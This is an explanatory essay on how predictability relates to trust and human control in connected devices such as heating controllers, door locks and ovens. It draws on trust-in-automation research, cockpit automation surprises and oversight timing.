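# Predictability, trust and human control in connected and autonomous devices

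## What it means for a device to be predictable

A connected device is a physical product with sensors or actuators that exchanges data over a network. An actuator is any part that acts on the physical world, such as a motor, a valve or a switch. Thermostats, door locks, ovens and robot vacuums all come in connected versions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use the term "IoT device" (for internet of things), and their *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) similarly defines it as a device that interacts with the physical world through sensing or actuating. Many of these products act without anyone pressing a button. They follow schedules, rules the owner wrote months ago, habits that software has inferred from past use or, more recently, spoken requests that a language model turns into commands.

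Whether people must be able to foresee what an automated device will do before they can sensibly trust or control it depends a good deal on what "foresee" means. An ordinary heating controller shows why.

### A heating controller and its loop

Suppose the controller hangs on a living-room wall with a target of 20 °C, and the sensor inside its case reads 19.2 °C. The software starts the boiler when the reading is below 19.5 °C and stops it when the reading is above 20.5 °C, half a degree either side of the target. The gap between these thresholds keeps the boiler from switching on and off every minute. Since 19.2 is below 19.5, the controller closes a relay, which is an electrically operated switch, and the boiler fires. The radiators warm the air until the reading passes 20.5 °C and the relay opens. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the sensor's reading leads to a decision, an actuator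 carries it out, and the resulting change in the room's air temperature affects the next reading.

An owner with a thermometer and those two thresholds could forecast nearly everything this device does. The network connection makes that harder. When the owner changes the target on a phone, the app typically sends the new number to the maker's servers, which pass it to the controller over the home's broadband. The servers may also store the schedule, fetch a weather forecast and estimate how quickly the house warms up. If the schedule calls for 20 °C at 7:00, the house has cooled to 16 °C overnight, and the estimate from past mornings is that it warms by two degrees an hour, the boiler starts at 5:00. On a milder morning, with the house at 18.5 °C, the boiler starts at 6:15.

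An owner hears the boiler start at five in the morning, two hours before the schedule calls for heat. Nothing has gone wrong, and the software has followed its rule exactly, but the owner cannot see some of the numbers the rule used because they are held in a data centre.

### Predictable to whom, and about what

Predictability is how well a given person, with the information they have, can foresee what a device will do in a given situation. An engineer who can look up the warming estimate can predict the boiler's five o'clock start, but the same start puzzles the owner.

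*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any predictor in a given family can reach within set limits on data, memory and computing power. Looser limits or a better family of predictors can therefore lower a system's unpredictability without any change to the system.

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) uses a distinction from uncertainty theory between two reasons a person can fail to foresee a device's behaviour. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not having seen enough, and more observation removes it. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from randomness in the device itself, so it remains however long the person watches. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even the best possible forecaster will be wrong on about three tosses in ten. The owner at five in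 the morning has the epistemic problem, which a few weeks of notes on overnight temperatures and start times would probably solve.

Predictability also depends on how finely the behaviour is described. From finest to coarsest, the owner might predict an exact action (the boiler will fire at 5:00), an outcome (the room will be at 20 °C by 7:00) or only a limit (the house will never drop below 5 °C while the frost protection works). The owner of this controller predicts actions badly, outcomes well and limits very well, which is enough for many purposes. Zhou and colleagues argue that with many AI systems it makes more sense to anticipate performance or safety than every step of the behaviour, partly because people often want outputs they could not have produced themselves.

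Predictability also depends on how far ahead the person looks. It is easy to predict what a device will do tomorrow morning but harder to predict what it will do next winter, because the maker may have changed the software by then. A claim that a device "is predictable" therefore means little unless we know who is predicting, from what information, at which level and over what period.

The official definition leaves most of this open. ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard introduced above, defines predictability as a property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output", as quoted in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint committee that writes AI standards. The committee adapted the phrase from a technical report on privacy, where the assumptions concerned personal data and its processing. "Stakeholders"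 can cover the owner, the installer and the maker, whose assumptions may differ a lot in quality. The definition also sets no threshold for "reliable" and does not specify whether "output" means the relay closing or the room being warm. It is adequate for a vocabulary, but someone would have to fill in these gaps before using it as a product requirement.

User interface designers had a narrower idea of predictability much earlier. *Usability paradigms and principles*, the textbook slides of Dix, Finlay and colleagues (1993), defines it as being able to work out the effect of future actions from past interaction. This emphasises the user's own actions, which suits a word processor, but a heating controller also acts when the user has done nothing.

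How predictable a system feels to people can differ from how well they actually predict it. Schuff and colleagues showed 200 people 20 example decisions from a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then had them guess its labels for new sentences. Explanations of the program's decisions changed how predictable it felt, but not how often people guessed right. Adding random noise to the program made people's guesses worse, but the program did not feel less predictable to them. Only 25 people saw each version of the program, and only once, so the lack of a drop in felt predictability is weak evidence about owners who live with a device for years. It is still a good reason to ask people to predict what a device will do, as well as asking how predictable it feels.

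### What predictability is easily confused with

A device is **deterministic** if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. Suppose the heating controller treats a sharp fall in temperature as an open window and keeps the boiler off for 30 minutes. The owner airs the room, shuts the window and turns the dial up, but gets no heat, although the same turn of the dial worked yesterday. The controller is deterministic, but the owner can't predict what it will do because the dial is visible and the timer isn't. A display reading "window open, 12 minutes left" would solve this problem without changing the control software. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) makes a related point about AI models whose output depends on an internal state as well as on the input, and adds that a system can be unpredictable even after it has stopped learning.

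A device can also be predictable when part of its behaviour is random. After a power cut, a maker might have each heating controller wait a random time of up to ten minutes, so that all the electric heaters on a street don't start at once. Owners can't forecast exactly when their heating will start, but they can count on it starting within ten minutes. One person Schuff and colleagues interviewed called this kind of behaviour "controlled random" and was willing to trust it.

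**Consistency** is how similar a system's behaviour is when the same task comes up again under the same conditions. A voice assistant may word its confirmations inconsistently, but if it always switches off the right lamp, its owner can still predict the part that matters. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view from one of the 18 senior practitioners interviewed, a software architect in defence surveillance who could accept variable wording as long as the facts were correct. Consistency also covers only repeated tasks, so an oven that bakes one tray the same way every time gives its owner little basis for predicting how it will bake two.

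A device's predictability differs from its **reliability**, which is the probability that it performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions. A lock that jams whenever its battery runs low may be quite unreliable, but if a warning light always comes on a day before, its owner can see each failure coming. A lock that jams once a year without warning is far more reliable, but its owner can't foresee the failures. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) makes the same distinction, since failing can itself be predictable. The ISO/IEC vocabulary makes the distinction slightly less clear by including consistency in its definition of reliability, "consistent intended behaviour and results".

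**Explainability** concerns the reasons for a result. Suppose a robot vacuum stops in the hall, and its log shows that its fall sensor registered a black rug as a staircase. The explanation comes too late for this run, but it helps with the next black rug. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish explaining a failure afterwards from anticipating it, using the example of a delivery robot that loses a parcel. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) notes that a person can predict a system's performance from its past record alone, without an explanation. For example, someone whose vacuum has got stuck under the same sofa for a week can predict that it will get stuck there again.

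Predictability does not require **correctness**. If the heating controller hangs above a lamp and reads two degrees too high, the room always ends up two degrees colder than the owner asked for. Once the owner notices, they can predict the error and set 22 to get 20. In the formal scheme of Zhou and colleagues, a system that always gives the worst possible result has an unpredictability of zero, as does one that always gives the best. Predictability alone is therefore a poor goal for a maker, since even a heater that never comes on is predictable.

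### Known failures and random failures

Predictability is useful when a device is imperfect, as every device is in practice. Two connected door locks that each fail to lock on 5 out of 100 commands are equally reliable, but one can be more predictable than the other. Suppose one lock fails only on the five commands given on frosty nights, and its owner knows that it sticks in frost. The other lock's five failures follow no pattern its owner can find.

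The owner of the frost-prone lock turns the key by hand on five nights and doesn't check the door on the other 95. The owner of the erratic lock has to walk to the door after all 100 commands or accept that it will be unlocked on five nights. If a check takes half a minute and locking by hand takes a minute, the first owner spends 5 minutes and the second spends 55, including 50 on checking.

In general terms, let *c* be the cost of a check, *m* the cost of doing the job by hand and *L* the cost of a failure that nobody notices:

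| | Owner's cost over 100 commands |
|---|---|
| Frost-prone lock | 5*m* |
| Erratic lock, checking every time | 100*c* + 5*m* |
| Erratic lock, never checking | 5*L* |

Checking the erratic lock is worth it when *L* is greater than 20*c* + *m*. With the times above, that means an unnoticed failure must do more than 11 minutes' worth of harm. An unlocked front door probably does that much harm, but a garden lamp left on probably doesn't. An owner with a house full of erratic devices would do best to check only the few commands whose failure would do that much harm.

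The frost-prone lock has an advantage only if its owner can recognise the bad situation before giving the command, and if the description of that situation closely matches when the lock fails. If the lock fails on only some frosty nights, and 20 of the 100 commands fall in frost, the owner turns the key 20 times to avoid five failures. That takes 20 minutes, still well short of 55. A description that misses a failure is worse than one that is too broad. If one of the five failures happens on a mild night, when the owner no longer checks the lock, the owner sleeps with the door unlocked.

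Zhou and colleagues make the same argument with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on how foggy it is, and two more on a mixture of both. The last two show no simple pattern. A passenger with a map can decide when to use the first car, but has little except the average to judge the last two by. One of the practitioners Bosch and colleagues interviewed, who leads development of crew-planning software for airlines, described the everyday form of this as the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, where most outputs are right but nobody can tell which ones are wrong.

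"Random" here means random to the owner. The erratic lock may fail whenever the home network is busy, and the maker's logs may show this. If so, the maker could turn an erratic lock into one with a known weakness by adding a sentence to the manual, which would cost far less than repairing the fault.

### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and control

*Trust* is a person's attitude that a device will serve their goals when they could be harmed if it does not. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists a simpler definition, the degree of confidence that a product will behave as intended. It leaves out the risk of harm, without which a person has little need to trust the device.

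*Reliance* means letting a device do a task, whatever the person's attitude to the device. A tenant who thinks the landlord's heating controller works badly may still rely on it all winter because the flat has no other heat.

*Trustworthiness* is a property of the device and the people behind it, and it can differ from users' trust, since people may trust an untrustworthy lock or distrust a good one. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". The practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed largely agreed on a simpler definition, that the system does what it should, does so consistently and does nothing else.

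*Human control* is a person's ability to get the behaviour they want from a device and to stop or correct it in time. The ISO/IEC term *controllability* refers only to the property of a device that lets a person or another outside agent intervene. A heating controller with an off switch is controllable in this sense even while its owner is on holiday and doesn't know that the boiler has been running for a week.

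## How predictable behaviour builds trust, and where it does not

Researchers who study trust in machines took much of their theory from work on trust between people. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) proposed that trust in a partner grows in three stages. The first is *predictability*, when one partner notices that the other behaves consistently, for instance by always ringing when they will be late. The second is *dependability*, a judgement about the person rather than particular acts. The third is *faith*, an emotional confidence that the partner will go on caring in situations the couple has never faced. Jieun Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* that the first two stages draw on past experience, while faith goes beyond it.

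Bonnie Muir, an engineering psychologist, applied the scheme to machines in 1994. Muir defined predictability as how consistently a machine seems to act in a given situation, dependability as how far a person can count on the machine as a whole, and faith as the expectation that it will cope with situations it has not yet faced. The owner of a new heating controller might learn in the first week that the boiler stops soon after the room reaches its target temperature. By December, they might count on the controller to keep the house warm. Faith would mean going away for a month in the coldest January for years without worrying that the pipes will freeze.

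If trust always grew in this order, predictability would be a precondition for the later stages. But Muir's scheme also included three things that people expect of those they trust, taken from the sociologist Bernard Barber: that the natural and moral order will persist, that the other party is competent, and that it will meet its *fiduciary responsibility*, the duty to put someone else's interests before its own. A machine could be predictably competent without predictably meeting that responsibility.

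### Matching trust to the device

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, sorts the information that supports trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does, how well and how predictably. *Process* is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is what its designers built it to do. For the heating controller, these would be its record of warm mornings, the way it estimates how fast the house warms up, and whether its maker designed it mainly to save the owner gas.

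Lee and See aim for appropriate trust, which may mean less trust. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a device and how well the device performs. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds what the device can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Distrust* is too little trust for what the device can do. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, describe the same problem in cars, where a distrustful driver keeps driving manually even when the automation would drive more safely.

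Trust can match a device's average reliability without reflecting when the device is likely to fail. An owner who expects either of the previous section's two door locks to work 95% of the time is well calibrated, but the owner of the frost-prone lock can do better by trusting it fully on mild nights and not at all on frosty ones. Lee and See define *resolution* as how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. They also describe *functional specificity*, which is high when a person's trust differs between a device's functions, as when someone trusts a robot vacuum to sweep but not to mop around a rug.

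When a device fails predictably, people can therefore get better at judging when to trust it without trusting it more overall. Most of the experiments measure only whether trust goes up or down, so their results may not show this improvement.

### Pumps with constant and random errors

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested Muir's scheme on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators had to keep the milk hot enough to pasteurise without burning it, and could either set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The researchers gave some pumps a constant error and others a variable one, and did the same to the display of the pump's rate. They asked operators how much they trusted the pump.

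Trust tended to grow with experience when the pump was accurate or had a constant error, but not when the error varied. This fits the idea that predictability builds trust. An operator who knows that a pump always runs 10% fast can ask for 18.2 litres a second to get 20.

Their other results fit the account less well. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to another function of the same pump, but not to other equipment. The stages also came in the reverse of the expected order. Faith best predicted trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. This seems reasonable in hindsight, because a newcomer has no record to predict from and must either start on faith or leave the automation off.

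Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant in software and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. Three of them let the main tank run empty and crashed the plant, which left nine to analyse. Each worked with all nine combinations of pump and display error. Their average trust, out of 100, was:

| Type of error | In the pump | In the display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 83 |
| Constant | 76 | 79 |
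| Variable | 80 | 75 |

Operators trusted the pump less when its display was randomly wrong than when the display was accurate. This was the only statistically clear difference between error types. The type of error in the pump itself made no clear difference overall.

This weakens the predictability account less than it seems to, because the two pump errors differed in size as well as in pattern. The constant error was 10%, while the random one had a standard deviation of 2%. At a setting of 20 litres a second, the pump with the constant error always delivered 2 litres too many, while the pump with the random error was usually within 0.8 litres of the request. Operators also processed less milk with the constant error, scoring 91 against 95. Nine of the 12 students noticed errors but could not say how the pump errors differed from the display errors, and a regular error helps people predict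 what a device will do only once they notice that it is regular.

Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage, from the first contact with the automatic pump to the main experiment. FORRT's public catalogue of replications lists the journal version of this experiment as the only attempt to repeat the 1996 study, *Trust in automation. Part II*, and marks it as failed. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the result. Lee measured dependability by asking operators how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to asking whether they trust it, and measured predictability by asking whether they could foresee the pump's behaviour from moment to moment. There were nine operators, and their answers to the different questions rose and fell together, so which question came first should not be given much weight. But predictability came first in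 neither the original nor the repeat, and a further repeat by Lee with engineering students also found that trust began with dependability.

### A helper that always misses the same way

*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) compares error patterns more cleanly. Thirty people, mostly postgraduates, played a game in which they defended cities by shooting down missiles. A software agent helped them aim, but they could take over the aiming at any moment, and only they could fire.

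The researchers built four imperfect agents. Playing alone, two of them hit about 70% of the missiles and two hit about 30%. Within each pair, one agent's aim was off in a constant direction, such as above and to the right of the target, and the other's was off at random. Because the agents in a pair performed about equally well alone, the comparison isolates the pattern of the errors far better than the pumps did. Players spent three 90-second rounds with each agent and rated their trust from 1 to 11 after every round.

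| Agent | Trust | Missiles destroyed by the pair | Seconds per round the player did the aiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, predictable errors | 7.8 | 82% | 5 |
| Reliable, random errors | 6.3 | 72% | 11 |
| Unreliable, predictable errors | 2.2 | 60% | 24 |
| Unreliable, random errors | 2.2 | 58% | 28 |
| Perfect aim | 10.6 | 98% | 1 |
| No agent | – | 64% | 25 |

With a reliable agent, predictable errors raised trust by about a point and a half and halved the time players spent correcting it. They did not raise trust in an unreliable agent. Players could learn which way it missed, and they reported slightly less mental effort than with an unreliable agent that missed at random, but they still did nearly as much aiming as they did without an agent. The summary claim that predictable agents earn more trust therefore holds only for agents that were already fairly reliable.

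Even for the good agents, players may not have valued predictability for its own sake. When an agent's errors were predictable, the pair also destroyed more missiles, because the player could allow for the bias. Players may just have trusted the agent that helped them win. If so, predictability builds trust by making a device more useful, which matters for the theory but makes little difference to a manufacturer.

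The players had under five minutes with each agent, and only a score was at stake. *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020) reported nearly the same findings a year earlier, but it is a conference paper by the same team, so it is not independent confirmation.

Older work on faults gives some indirect support. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews studies of how trust changes from one use to the next and reports that a failure lowers trust much more than a success raises it. In the best known of these studies, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run a pasteurisation plant for 50 trials and made a pump fail on trials 26 and 40. Jieun Lee recounts that trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even if the fault continued. One plausible explanation is that operators had learned what the faulty pump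 would do and could work around it.

### Telling people where a device fails

People can also learn about a device's errors by being told. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who saw these mistakes came to distrust even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

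Jieun Lee reviews studies of driving automation that reach different conclusions about how information affects drivers' trust. Du and colleagues (2019) found that drivers trusted a car more when they received information about its automation before a failure than after it. Hergeth and colleagues (2016) found that drivers who knew about a system's limits in advance began with less trust than drivers who did not. Victor and colleagues (2018) reported that drivers trusted the automation too much after receiving a detailed description.

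These results conflict less if the goal is to calibrate trust. A good warning should lower trust where the device is weak and leave it unchanged elsewhere. It could then raise or lower a person's overall trust rating, depending on what they believed before. A warning that raises trust everywhere, as the explanation in the soldier experiment seems to have done, promotes the device more than it informs people about its weaknesses.

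The cause of an error may matter as well as its pattern. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) had people decide whether to close a school because of expected snow, using automated forecasts that were right 70% or 90% of the time and came with or without the raw data behind them. The errors came from the difficulty of predicting noisy weather in one experiment (208 people) and from mistakes in the algorithm's calculations in the other (163 people). Short concludes that error type, reliability and data transparency all affect use, but the comparison between error types is weaker than one within a single experiment because different people saw each type. The distinction matters for household devices because a maker can fix a miscalculation but cannot remove the noise in what a device is trying to predict.

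### Predicting harm

The evidence so far suggests that predictable behaviour often helps people trust a device that already works well. Constantine (2006) goes further in *Trusted Interaction*, an essay on interface design, calling predictability "arguably the most important single factor in promoting trust in interaction". The essay's example is an old Microsoft Office feature that shortened each menu to the commands a person had used recently. It was meant to save time, but users complained that they never knew what they would see when they opened a menu. Constantine adds that predictability is more than consistency, since people can trust an entirely new feature if it behaves as they expect.

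*Trust as Extended Control* (2021) offers a stronger theory from neuroscience, in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next. It defines trust in a machine as high confidence in predicting how the machine will respond to one's actions. Someone who trusts a robot arm in this sense feels "virtual control" over it, much as they feel control over their own arm.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argue that predictability is not enough for trust in organisations. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person who trusts them. In their example, a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news. Staff can predict this perfectly, but it makes them no more willing to report a problem. Trust also requires that the expected behaviour be acceptable to the person taking the risk. Mayer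 and colleagues therefore based trust on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

Doing what users want is a separate requirement from being predictable, even if people who call a device predictable usually mean both. Constantine similarly writes of a system that does "what we expect and what we ask", but lists competence and benevolence alongside predictability.

### Trust where prediction runs out

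Another objection is that trust and prediction almost exclude each other. If someone knows for certain what a machine will do, they take no risk in using it and have nothing to trust it with. This argument depends on conditions that Durante (2010) sets out in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*. A person who trusts has some but not all of the relevant information, and something important stays outside their control. Durante also cites the cognitive scientists Castelfranchi and Falcone, who hold that trust requires a belief about the other party's qualities, such as competence and willingness, that explains why a forecast from past frequencies should hold.

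Some philosophers conclude that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, because a machine should be fully predictable. Durante disagrees because software agents that act on their own always leave some uncertainty. Lee and See similarly argue that trust guides people when complex automation is impractical to understand completely, and that trust tends to matter less in stable settings with fixed procedures.

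*Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (Danks, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of trust. A person can trust a computer because they know what it will do, or trust their wife, who sometimes surprises them, because they know her values and how she reasons. Danks doubts that people can build the second kind of trust in a self-driving car by watching it drive. When a ball rolls into the road, a human driver slows down in case a child follows. The car may register only an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed. A passenger who assumes that the car reasons as they do will wrongly expect it to slow down when a child may be about to run into the road.

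Players in Daronnat and colleagues' study gave the near-perfect agent almost the highest possible trust score. These results do not necessarily refute the idea that trust belongs only where prediction fails, because players were asked only whether they could trust the agent, and most people would answer that by saying how confident they were. The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means and partly about which evidence a person should use once they can no longer predict what a device will do from its past behaviour.

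### A heating controller that serves its maker

The pump and missile-game experiments cannot settle this question, because nobody in them gained from the operator's loss. The pasteurisation questionnaire measured even Muir's "fiduciary responsibility" by whether the pump did its designed task and kept up the volume in the system. The makers of many connected devices continue to profit from them after the sale, so a test case has to include such a maker.

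Suppose a heating controller's maker earns a commission from a gas supplier on every unit of gas the boiler burns. Every evening at six, without fail, the software raises the target temperature by one degree for two hours. The owner knows all this from the app's log and the terms of sale, and can predict when the target will rise, by how much, and what it will add to the bill. They would still be foolish to believe that the controller will serve their goals when those goals conflict with the maker's income.

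Predictability is therefore not enough for trust, and the argument Mayer and colleagues make about bosses also holds for devices. The case is also a problem for the theory of virtual control. The owner is fully confident in their predictions, so on that measure alone they should trust the controller completely. The theory does also require the goals of person and robot to match, but then matching goals contribute something to trust that confidence in prediction cannot.

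The owner can still rely on the controller by setting the target to 19 °C between six and eight to get 20 °C, just as an operator can allow for a pump that runs fast. This precaution works only as long as the software stays the same. If the maker can change it overnight, months of temperature records are a poor guide to next winter. The commission is a better guide, because it gives a maker who has shifted the temperature by one degree a reason to shift it by two. The second objection is therefore also right here, since the maker's motive is useful evidence when the device's record can't show what it will do next. In Lee and See's terms, the owner has excellent information about performance and needs to look at purpose.

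An owner can trust a device without being able to predict its exact actions. For example, a connected valve on the water main shuts off the supply while the owner is running a bath. The app reports a steady flow to the kitchen, where a pipe under the sink has cracked. The owner could not have foreseen the shutdown but would probably trust the valve more afterwards.

The owner did expect something, though. They expected the valve to stop a leak, and not to leave the house without water for no reason. If they had no expectation of that kind, it would be hard to say what their trust consisted of. Whether predictability is a precondition depends on the level of behaviour, as in the previous section, and on whether the question concerns trust or *warranted* trust, meaning trust for which a person has good evidence:

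| | For trust | For warranted trust |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to predict exact actions | Often helpful | Often helpful |
| Being able to predict outcomes and limits | Helpful, but people can trust without it | Necessary, but not sufficient |

People can trust a device whose outcomes they cannot predict, because trust, as an attitude, requires only the belief that things will go well. The operators Muir and Moray studied initially based their trust on faith. In the study by Schuff and colleagues described earlier, random noise made a program harder to predict, but it did not make the program feel less predictable. A familiar brand or a confident voice could plausibly also lead people to believe that things will go well.

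Warranted trust requires more than predictability. An owner who has good evidence that a device will serve their goals can, almost by definition, predict its outcomes at least roughly. This does not require certainty or technical knowledge, and a safety certificate from a competent tester may be all the information the owner needs. But an owner can predict a device's outcomes without having evidence that those outcomes will suit them. If the maker profits from the device's use, that evidence must cover the maker's interests too.

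Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, makes a similar distinction for AI systems that act on a person's behalf. Users grant trust, and makers can only offer them justification for it. Possible justifications include limits on what a system may do, a person or body who answers for the results, and a practical way to challenge mistakes. Several of these would help the owner of the commission-earning controller far more than another month of the device behaving the same way every evening.

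The claim that predictability is necessary but not sufficient for trust rests mostly on conceptual argument. The experiments support the more modest claim that predictable errors help people use and trust a good device, though most of the evidence comes from students using screens. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017) compared trust across different kinds of technology and warned that earlier findings may not apply to consumer products. Highly trained operators were once the main users of automation, whereas the owner of a connected oven usually has no training.

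## Why people need to predict a device in order to control it

A person can trust a device without doing anything, but to control it they have to get the behaviour they want and stop or correct the device in time. Kandul and colleagues call predictability a prerequisite for effective control, since people who cannot foresee a malfunction may step in too late. How far this holds depends on what a person has to do to supervise the device.

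### Five steps and a deadline

A person who supervises a device forms an expectation of what it will do, watches it, notices a departure from the expectation, decides what to do and acts. Let *n*, *d* and *a* be the times it takes to notice, decide and act, and let *H* be the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the harm. The person has control only if

*n* + *d* + *a* < *H*

The time to act includes any wait before the action takes effect, since an oven stays hot after someone switches it off.

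Suppose a connected oven starts heating at two in the afternoon because its owner set a schedule last week and forgot about it. There is a cardboard pizza box inside. The oven immediately sends an "oven on" message to the owner's phone. Smoke appears after 8 minutes, and the box catches fire after 12. With these invented but plausible times, the owner has 4 minutes from the smoke or 12 minutes from the message:

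| Where the owner is | First sign | Notice | Decide | Act | Total | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | Smoke | 0.5 min | 0.5 min | 1 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| In the garden | Smoke | 3 min | 0.5 min | 2 min | 5.5 min | 4 min |
| At work | Message | 6 min | 1 min | 2 min | 9 min | 12 min |

The owner at work prevents the fire and the owner in the garden doesn't, despite being much closer to the oven. But the message only helps an owner who expected the oven to be off. Someone who assumes a family member is cooking will read it and do nothing.

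People who can accurately predict what a device will do have more time to act, because they can recognise trouble at an earlier sign. They also notice and decide faster. Someone who remembers an oven's schedule will go straight to the oven when they smell smoke, and an owner who remembers it at breakfast can take out the box left inside without rushing.

Deciding whether to take over may also take effort. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), eight chess players shared each move with an AI, so that one chose the type of piece and the other chose where it went. Players looked more widely over the board before turns when they swapped roles than before turns when they didn't. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result suggests that *d* is rarely zero.

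### When the first sign comes too late

An *automation surprise* is an action by an automated system that its user did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, studied these surprises in airline cockpits. A surprise begins with a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is set up to do. Crews generally notice this gap when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then they may have too little time to recover.

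Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, they don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The heating controller that starts the boiler at five in the morning meets all three conditions. Its owner gave no instruction that morning, doesn't know about the warming estimate and sees only a temperature on the display.

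*Mode error* is a common cause of these surprises. It happens when a person gives a device an instruction meant for one mode while it is in another. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. Its autopilot could fly a descent at either a chosen angle or a chosen vertical speed, and pilots set both with the same knob and read both in the same window. One likely explanation is that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree path loses about 880 feet a minute, so this one would have been descending nearly four times as fast as its crew expected.

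The Commission of Investigation recommended that the A320 show the chosen value on the pilots' main flight display and that the small window show it unambiguously, in its proper units. These changes make it easier for pilots to foresee what the autopilot is about to do, without affecting how it flies.

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested whether pilots would catch this error. Twelve airline pilots flew simulated landing approaches using the angle mode. During one approach, an experimenter deliberately triggered the vertical speed mode instead. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well off its intended path. The pilots hadn't selected the wrong mode themselves, so they had no mistake of their own to remember. But they were professionals whose task was to monitor the approach,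 and they gave it more attention than people give an oven.

Household devices can cause the same mistake. If one dial on an oven sets either the temperature or the cooking time, a person who turns it to 200 to set the temperature may set the time to 200 minutes instead.

### Leaving the rare cases to people

Designers often automate whatever they can and leave people to handle the failures. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that this gives people a task they are poorly suited to. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect the failures, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm stops working.

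Deciding and acting also get harder. Experienced operators of an industrial plant can move it smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, whereas inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched the plant for years may now control it like a beginner. Operators also need time to learn what the plant is currently doing, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over for this reason. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't get this time, and the process is usually already going wrong.

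Bainbridge's advice depends on how much time there is to respond. If a process can run for several minutes while someone works out what is wrong, a person can shut it down by hand. If it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, which is why Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Suppose a boiler gradually loses power over a winter. The heating controller runs it a little longer each week, so the living room stays at 20 °C until the coldest night, when the boiler can no longer keep up and the owner first notices a problem. If the app had shown the boiler's daily running time, the owner could have noticed weeks earlier.

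The paper argues from industrial experience and earlier research, and the operators it discusses are paid and trained. Its conclusion that the most successful automation may need the most operator training is hard to apply at home, where almost nobody practises dealing with a faulty oven. The case against relying on rare human intervention is therefore probably stronger in a kitchen than in a control room.

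### How well people predict an AI

To supervise a device, a person needs some expectation of what it will do. Kandul and colleagues measured how accurately people can predict an AI compared with a human doing the same task. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the researchers wanted a benchmark for how much predictability that oversight needs.

In the study, 119 students played a video game called lunar lander, in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to set it down between two flags. They first played 30 practice rounds and landed successfully in only 10.5% of them. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, and the students guessed whether the ship would land safely. They could earn money for correct guesses but did not learn after each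 guess whether it was right.

The AI and the human succeeded equally often in the recordings, 60% of the time. One group of students knew which of them was flying, and another did not. The shares of correct guesses were:

| | AI, successful landings | Human, successful landings | AI, failed landings | Human, failed landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students knew who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% | 54.2% | 65.9% |
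| Students did not know | 58.6% | 65.6% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

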